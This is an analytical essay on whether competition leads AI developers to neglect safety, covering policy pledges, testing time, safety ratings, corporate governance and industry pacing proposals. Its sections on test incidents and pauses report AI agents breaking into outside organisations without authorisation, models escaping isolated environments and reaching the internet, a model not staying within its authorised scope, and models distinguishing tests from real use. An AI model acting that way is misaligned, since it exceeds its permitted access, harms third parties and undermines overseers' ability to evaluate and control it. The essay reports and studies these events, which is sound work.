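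On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The framework permits this if the safeguards are good enough, so the release did not necessarily break the promise about Critical models. But OpenAI judged the safeguards itself, and it stood to profit from the release.

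### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to hold back dangerous models whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, removed the unconditional pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

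Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

This is the most direct evidence of competition weakening a safety promise, because Anthropic itself names competition as the cause. It isn't conclusive, since a firm that had found its promise too burdensome would rather blame its rivals than itself. The old policy also had other problems. Anthropic had already loosened its testing rules in 2024 after finding that a fixed three-month schedule pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

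Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, replaces the old pledge with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises do not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
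| All relevant competitors can make such an argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific |

The promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. Roughly, these could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. The second promise also requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single careless or secretive one releases Anthropic from it. The models of racing predict the most neglect in the case in the last row. Anthropic clarified in April that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but this leaves the decision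 entirely open.

Anthropic argues that the change benefits the public. If a careful developer stopped alone, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. In Gan's calculation, by contrast, restraint by a single firm made a catastrophe somewhat less likely. But Gan's firms are all equally careful, and Anthropic's argument depends on its being more careful than the rest. It may be, but any developer can believe this of itself, and in Tan's model, two rivals who both believe it will both hurry.

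Anthropic writes that no situation had yet arisen in which it would have had to stop while others went ahead, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage. This is less serious than breaking the promise in the middle of a dangerous training run, but it is also how a firm would behave if it expected that disadvantage.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic replies that it always intended its Responsible Scaling Policy to change with experience. Its board can approve a new version in consultation with an outside trust, and the company only has to publish that version by the day it takes effect. Because Anthropic can rewrite its promises so easily, they give rivals little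 reason to hold back in return.

The new policy does add some duties. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks from its models and disclose when it has removed sensitive passages from a report. It also aims to have outside experts review the reports. These measures make it easier to see how much risk the company is taking, but they don't require it to take less.

### Testing time, staff and money

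The time and money a developer puts into safety are better evidence than the wording of its policies, but harder to find out about. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed the shorter periods on pressure to release quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder notes that the reports appeared shortly before OpenAI published its revised framework.

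OpenAI attributed the shorter testing times to greater efficiency, including automation. This is partly plausible, since a small update to an existing model needs less testing than a new one, and the framework combines automated tests for every covered model with occasional deeper studies. But testing was also becoming less reliable, which would make the reduction in testing time matter more. Bengio and colleagues report that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from ordinary use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

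Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the release was only experimental, but the public could already use the model. Publishing the document late doesn't show that a company skipped its tests, but it means that customers and critics lack the results when they would be most useful, and that the company can benefit from an early launch before anyone can object.

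OpenAI made the clearest public promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it said it would devote, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that much computing power. If the report is right, OpenAI broke a measurable promise. It is less clear whether competition was the reason. ChatGPT's popularity had made computing power scarce inside the company, and a monopolist facing the same demand might also have broken the promise.

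Reliable figures on safety staff are scarce. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks developers about their safety teams in a survey, but only five of the nine companies it rated in 2026 returned it. Better figures would still be hard to interpret, because some employees in a safety department stop a chatbot from insulting people, while others test whether it could help make a virus. A department can also grow from 100 people to 150 and still become a smaller share of the company if the company doubles in size.

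### What the safety ratings measure

The survey is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most detailed regular rating of AI companies. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers, and support for safety laws. Seven independent experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, each weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

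| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received a lower grade in 2026 and one received a higher grade. This is consistent with competition weakening safety work, but the institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could have fallen without the company becoming less careful.

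All the companies face competition, yet Anthropic scored four times as high on the index as xAI, for which the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Competition evidently leaves firms a good deal of choice. The best-known leaders also scored higher than most of the firms behind them, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict if weaker firms take more risks to catch up. But richer firms can also afford more people to write safety documents, and publishing raises a firm's score.

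No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, and the reviewers called these efforts "entirely inadequate". They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making the promises depend on competitors. Similar changes at four leading American developers are stronger evidence of a common pressure than Anthropic's decision alone, but the companies could also have copied one another or all found that their first promises were badly written.

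The institute is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several reviewers are also well known for warning about AI, though they have relevant expertise and gave different companies widely different grades. Mistral, which came last, said the method did not suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek had not answered the survey.

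A low grade is a judgement that a company does too little to reduce risk. It doesn't show that the company would do more without rivals, and even a perfect score wouldn't settle whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-made content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

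Companies that gave too little weight to harm to outsiders would be expected to neglect security more than labels on AI-made pictures. Someone who steals a model can misuse it against anyone, whereas a label costs little to add and customers may like it. The scores are consistent with this, but they can't separate neglect from secrecy, because a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public.

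In its earlier index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that practices fell short of public commitments, and described a widening gap between three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the rest. When only the more careful firms keep a promise, they risk losing customers to the less careful ones.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts outside the AI companies to rate 24 risks over several rounds. The experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and a chance of no more than 10 percent with practical safety measures in place. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or less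 tangible harms on a similar scale.

These are opinions about the future. Competition overlaps with the other risks on the list, because a race causes harm through things like cyberattacks and unsafe systems. The experts also thought that developers were among those most responsible for reducing the risks, while users and the public were most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues describe this mismatch as a source of misaligned incentives, which is the external harm in the argument's first premise.

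### When tests harmed other organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had not authorised the agents to attack a real company. Hugging Face got nothing from the test but had to investigate the attack and secure its systems. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

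Anthropic had similar accidents. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency, which reported the disclosure, also wrote that a harmful software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems.

These are clear cases of external harm. If each of 100 organisations spent $20,000 checking its computers, the total would be $2 million, and none of it would appear in OpenAI's accounts unless OpenAI compensated them. OpenAI could easily pay this, so Shavell's judgment-proof problem, in which an injurer lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes, does not arise. The victims bear the cost only if they don't sue or settle, and most won't do either over a few days of an engineer's time.

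The accidents alone do not establish neglect. Testing for dangerous abilities is a safety measure, so a developer that put a high value on the safety of strangers might still have run such a test and misconfigured it. Establishing neglect would require evidence that the developers recognised the risk and declined to pay for better isolation because the damage would fall on others. The number of organisations affected suggests that OpenAI's precautions were too weak, but does not explain why. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a trial review earlier in the year.

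### Pauses and delays in 2026

The best evidence against neglect comes from the same summer, when several developers stopped profitable or useful work although no law or agreement required them to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI paused training again in September, for 11 days, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

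| Restraint | What prompted it | What the firm gave up | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents' escape and the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks of training aimed at new releases, and a later start for its largest planned run | The large run restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | 11 days of training and internal use of its most capable models | October 1 |
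| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authority | A public release planned for October | None known |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training environments | Followed the disclosure of its own break-ins | Several weeks of some training, and outside cyberattack tests | Lasted several weeks |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns, according to Mark Zuckerberg | An earlier release | None known |

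The cost of OpenAI's 11-day delay is uncertain. In Gan's model, a one-month lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises a firm's chance of winning from 33 to 35 percent. If falling behind lowers the chance about as much as getting ahead raises it, an 11-day delay would lower it by about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion if the prize is $500 billion. The true cost was probably smaller, because OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents look for ways out of its own systems. The agents found flaws that OpenAI needed to fix anyway, including one in a data compression program that many other companies use.

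OpenAI's rivals did not obviously slow down when it did. During OpenAI's pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after its chief executive had called for pacing, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, though it restricted access at first. The companies must have trained these models earlier, so the launch dates aren't evidence of how fast they were training in late September, but neither company delayed its launch to match OpenAI's pause. OpenAI therefore accepted a disadvantage that these rivals did not, which a firm interested only in its competitive position would have avoided.

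In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back some training. Each had had its own accidents, so this is weak evidence that either was responding to the other's restraint.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such a model is dangerous to other people, but it is also a bad product. Customer pressure alone could therefore explain the decision, which makes it a less convincing example of concern for outsiders.

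Meta's delay is harder still to assess. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg cited it while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He had a reason to present the delay as responsible, because doing so supported his argument that companies could be trusted to set their own pace. The delay could have come partly from ordinary engineering problems.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, is stronger evidence of care for outsiders. In April 2026 the company gave it only to a handful of trusted organisations, as NDTV reports. It waited until June to release a successor, with more safeguards, to the public. A general release would have brought in customers immediately, but many of the resulting attacks would have hit hospitals and banks. But the restriction may also have benefited Anthropic by making the model seem more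 impressive and keeping the government friendly. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, to allow unrestricted use of its models.

Other developers have shown more modest restraint. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models when they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists, so they cost the companies some business. They don't require a company to fall behind its competitors, which may be why they are more common than pauses.

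### Whether firms respond to danger or embarrassment

Most of the pauses in training came after something went wrong at the firm that paused. This may mean that developers respond more to their own embarrassment than to the risk they create for others. OpenAI had been warned for years that advanced AI could be dangerous, sometimes by its own chief executive, but it stopped training only after its agents broke into another company.

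However, the Hugging Face accident also showed OpenAI that its precautions were worse than it had thought. A developer that cared about everyone equally would also have stopped to fix them, and would have reacted more to its own accident than to a rival's, because its own accident revealed more about its systems. The two explanations differ on what a firm would do when the public doesn't yet know of the danger, or when the accident happens to another firm.

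The September pause is a partial test. OpenAI says it began on September 20, several days before the press reported it, so public criticism of that incident did not force the company to stop. But OpenAI was already under investigation in the Senate over Hugging Face and could expect the news to come out. The Associated Press also linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The company may have acted early because it cared about the risk, or because it expected a second escape to look much worse than the first.

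Embarrassment is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, which was a response to what the model could do, not to an accident. GPT-6.1 Astra is a mixed case, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests but was already under intense scrutiny.

How firms responded to each other's accidents fits the embarrassment reading better. Developers build and test their agents in similar ways, so the attack on Hugging Face was a warning to all of them, but none of the training pauses in the table followed a rival's accident alone. Anthropic's pause followed break-ins by its own models, and the late-September launches went ahead although OpenAI had just found that its agents could still get out.

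OpenAI ended its pause once it was satisfied with its own repairs. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified the fixes for the weaknesses they had found, The Straits Times reports. Waiting for that verification would have delayed OpenAI further in the race, while outsiders would have received most of the benefit.

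## Investors, directors and staff

Customers, courts and insurers make a developer pay for only part of the harm it does to outsiders. The company's owners, directors and staff could still choose to take the rest into account. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, described in the last section, suggests that some of them sometimes do. But frontier developers need enormous sums from investors and pay their staff partly in shares, so the people best placed to insist on caution often lose money by doing so.

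### Who can overrule a profitable decision

Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary American company, but courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that this largely protects even ordinary directors who take outsiders into account. Meta's board could therefore lawfully hold back a profitable model, although many people assume that directors must always pursue profit. In practice the choice belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, whose special shares carry a majority of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes. Founders with this much voting power can disregard the public's interests as well as pressure from impatient investors.

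OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. The law lets directors be careful but does little to compel them. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud can't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Shareholders can, but courts defer to the board, and few shareholders would sue because the directors had favored profit. Both companies have therefore given a separate body power over the directors.

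OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, then set up subsidiaries that could sell shares. In 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The Foundation's safety committee can also block any company action related to safety and security, and on those matters the directors must disregard investors. These formal powers are strong. However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to overrule the company also help run it.

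Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself but can choose directors who would.

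Anthropic's seven founders control most other shareholder votes through a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of them. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

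| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could stop a release that the chief executive wanted | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board | The nonprofit's board fired the chief executive in 2023, then took him back |
| Anthropic | The trust for a majority, the founders for the rest | The board | None |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board | None |
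| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody in practice, because he is the chief executive | None |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that its management will sometimes stop work. They don't fill the gap in the last column, because the Foundation's powers matter when management won't stop work itself.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* sets out their reasoning. Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its safeguards offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 shares would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. But her shares have perhaps a one-in-ten-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing to sell is worth about $5 to her, while selling gains her $10,000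 if the bid succeeds. She sells, and so do thousands of others who dislike the plan. If directors foresee this, they drop the safeguards themselves to keep control. Many directors also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could prevent this with a social purpose in the company's charter, shares with unequal voting rights, or a board that shareholders can't remove. Anthropic has used versions of all three. Its prospectus warned investors that the arrangement could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports.

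The Harvard chapter argues that such defences guard against the wrong people. AI companies pay scarce researchers in shares and have also given shares to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any shareholder does and can cripple the company by leaving.

Its main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman. The directors had no shareholders to satisfy and no duty to make money. But 700 of the 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. Altman had said that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Within days the board took him back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

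The employees had a lot of money at stake. A share sale then under way valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the firing, outside investors began to withdraw and considered valuing the shares at zero. But employees might also have signed because they trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. The chapter describes its account as partly speculative. The episode is much better evidence that staff and suppliers can defeat a board than that they did so out of greed.

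The legal scholar Tallarita reached a similar conclusion soon afterwards, writing that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain its executives as well as its investors (Board Agenda, 2023).

### Whether guardians can resist

Some evidence suggests that directors bound to a mission can keep a company to it. Foundations own many companies in Europe, and in the research reviewed in the Harvard chapter, these companies were relatively successful and sometimes better at keeping to a mission. They do best when the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI does not meet the first condition because its boards overlap. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees probably would not meet the second, since they served one-year terms and two had already left without being replaced.

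By October 2026 four of the five seats had trustees again. According to Lichtenberg, they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. An experienced central banker may well be better than a machine-learning researcher at standing up to a chief executive. But trustees who can't judge a safety test themselves will depend on management's account of it.

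Fried and Reiter object that guardians may do too much. They point to Ben & Jerry's, the only other company they know of that let self-appointed guardians override its investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could defend the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. It then overrode the directors and enabled the Israeli company to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

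They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's attempt to remove Altman nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and the researchers reported to be most concerned with safety ended up leaving to start competitors. The pattern is a warning about guardians who act suddenly without the support they need, but it is weak evidence against guardians in general, because there are only two cases and nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe.

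Anthropic's designers included what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. They approve of it because trustees who can lose their power are less likely to act rashly. The drawback for the public is that the trust can safely make only small sacrifices, while avoiding a catastrophe could require a very large one. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and the employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, the final say belongs to the insiders with equity, whom the Harvard chapter regards as the main source of drift.

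### Capital and the stock market

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and published its filing on October 26. Its shares were due to begin trading on November 19, after a sale that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) calls the sale the biggest initial public offering in history. In June, OpenAI was also moving ahead with a listing, according to Fortune (2026), but it had not listed when Anthropic published its filing. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to list first.

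The new shareholders have little voting power, because all the publicly sold shares together carry at most 49.9 percent of the votes and the trust picks most of the directors. Their influence comes from Anthropic's need to sell more shares later. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and has committed to nearly $266 billion in minimum payments for computing and about $321 billion in leases that have yet to begin. The cash and investments would cover less than a quarter of these commitments, so the rest must come from customers, lenders or investors.

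Commitments of this size make it expensive to wait. Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI arm, itself a rival developer, about $3.1 billion a month under one contract. An 11-day pause, as long as OpenAI's in September, would cost about $1.1 billion in rent under that contract alone if the computers stood idle, though Anthropic could use some of them to serve customers. Anthropic also depends on new products, with models less than six months old bringing in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the September quarter. Many customers would presumably keep using an older model if a new one came late, but Grandhi notes that many lack long-term contracts and can cut their spending as competitors improve.

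Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in its IPO, above the target range of $70 to $78, even though the filing warned that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had raised the possibility that investors would mark the shares down because of this mission. The record sum Anthropic raised counts against the idea that capital markets refuse to fund companies that tell investors they may sometimes put safety first.

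However, the price doesn't show that investors would accept a costly delay, because they may not have expected one. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he reads it as ruling out unilateral pacing by Anthropic. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

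In August, Anthropic gave up some revenue by cutting off customers who had broken its policies. It estimates that these customers brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September, or roughly $2 billion. How much this shows concern for outsiders depends on which rules the customers broke, since a developer's policies also protect its own business.

A listing also changes the position of insiders. At the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion once they give away the 80 percent they have each pledged. Employees can now see how cautious decisions affect the value of their savings. But Fortune points out that they can also sell their shares, and a researcher who has already paid off her house can afford to resign over a bad decision.

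The Harvard chapter suggests paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. This could work for faults that appear quickly, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. It would do little about a danger that emerges ten years later, because such share awards typically pay out after three years and recruits wouldn't wait much longer. Someone also has to judge whether the company met its goals. According to the chapter, an outside body like Anthropic's trust would do this more reliably than a board whose own commitment to safety might weaken.

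### Owning shares in several rivals

An investor who owned every developer would have no reason to want them to race. In the earlier example of three firms competing for a $500 billion prize, the firm that sped up gained $40 billion on average, while each rival lost $35 billion. The table shows how this affects investors with different holdings.

| Holding | Average result when the first firm speeds up |
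|---|---|
| 10% of the first firm | +$4 billion |
| 10% of the first firm and 10% of one rival | +$0.5 billion |
| 10% of all three | −$3 billion |

Owning two of the three firms isn't quite enough, because some of the gain still comes from the third.

Some large investors hold shares in more than one developer. Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, though later share sales may have reduced its stake. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, also gives the 27 percent figure. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the companies due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares privately alongside the public sale. Together, the buyers would get less than 2 percent of Anthropic, in addition to anything they already held. Amazon held Anthropic notes, convertible into shares, that were worth $108.6 billion at the end of June.

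*The “Safety” Cartel* argues that such stakes align the companies' incentives without any agreement. The actual holdings look too uneven to do this. With the figures in the example, an investor that owned 27 percent of one developer would want it to slow down only if the investor's stakes in the two rivals totaled more than about 31 percent. Alphabet owns all of Google's AI business, so its stakes in the two rivals would have to total more than 114 percent, for instance more than 57 percent of each.

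Several of these investors are also suppliers to the developers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud, and Nvidia sells the chips that the whole industry competes to buy. A slower race could protect the value of these investors' shares while reducing their sales. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without general voting rights, so to influence the company they would have to use their power as suppliers. That power is considerable, since 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

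A pension fund with a small stake in every listed company has the best reason to prefer caution. It owns shares in AI developers and in the banks and hospital chains that cyberattacks would hit, so it bears some of the harm that each developer imposes on others. But it has almost no say at Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet, where founders hold most of the ordinary votes.

### What staff can force

Employees have more leverage than public shareholders, because a developer can't quickly replace them. Suppose a walkout by 200 researchers would set a company back a month. In Gan's model, a month's lead is worth roughly two percentage points in the chance of winning, or $10 billion if the prize is $500 billion. To avoid that loss, the company would readily spend $200 million on a security measure, but it wouldn't agree to a three-month pause, which would set it back further than the walkout.

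The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI succeeded under conditions that a safety protest would rarely have. Nearly all employees joined, another company had offered them all jobs, and their demand also protected the value of their shares. Staff who ask for slower development are asking colleagues to accept a loss. If only the most worried employees leave, the company loses the people most likely to object next time.

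The staff statement mentioned earlier, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, asked only for tools to pace development. A narrow request is easier to sign, and the tools would be useful if companies or governments later decided to slow down. But an employer can welcome such a letter without giving anything up. The letter may have helped persuade the company heads who endorsed pacing two months later, though that summer's break-ins by AI agents would have been reason enough without it.

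Resignations have often strengthened a competitor. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they feared it would not develop AI safely, and the two companies are now roughly level. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati also started AI companies after leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic. Such moves can give a more careful company better researchers, but they can also add another firm to the race.

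Employees who leave can describe what they saw if the law and their contracts allow it. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to their superiors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

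The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may fall outside it. It also suits a tester who finds that managers hid a dangerous result better than a researcher who thinks the company is following its own published rules and still moving too fast, because the researcher probably has nothing definite to report.

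## Agreements between competitors, and rules that bind them all

A chief executive who shares her staff's worries can slow her own company but not its rivals. The remaining restraints would apply to all developers at once, either through an agreement to hold back or through government rules. Collective risk neglect has several causes, and a remedy for one may do little about another.

| Cause | Remedies that act on it | What these remedies leave alone |
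|---|---|---|
| A firm pays for only part of the harm | Liability, or a tax or fee on risk | The gain from overtaking rivals |
| Being first pays | A speed limit for everyone, or a rule that shares out the prize | Harm to people outside the industry |
| Each firm doubts that the others will hold back | Verification by outsiders | Firms that would race even against a rival they trusted |

A limit on how fast firms develop AI is unlikely to last without verification, though verification alone doesn't slow development. As Gan notes, firms that all obey the same limit keep their relative positions, so a firm that secretly broke it would still get ahead.

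### Amodei's three steps

The best-known plan for slowing all AI developers came from the head of Anthropic on September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had worked together against targets that nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

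In the first step, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In one such limit, described by the law firm Holland & Knight, a developer whose model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before developing it further. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

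Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning.

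Evaluators can reassure a firm's rivals only if they have enough access and don't depend on the firm's goodwill. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the developers have given evaluators some access, but less than an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Payments of that size give Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

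On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as well as before release.
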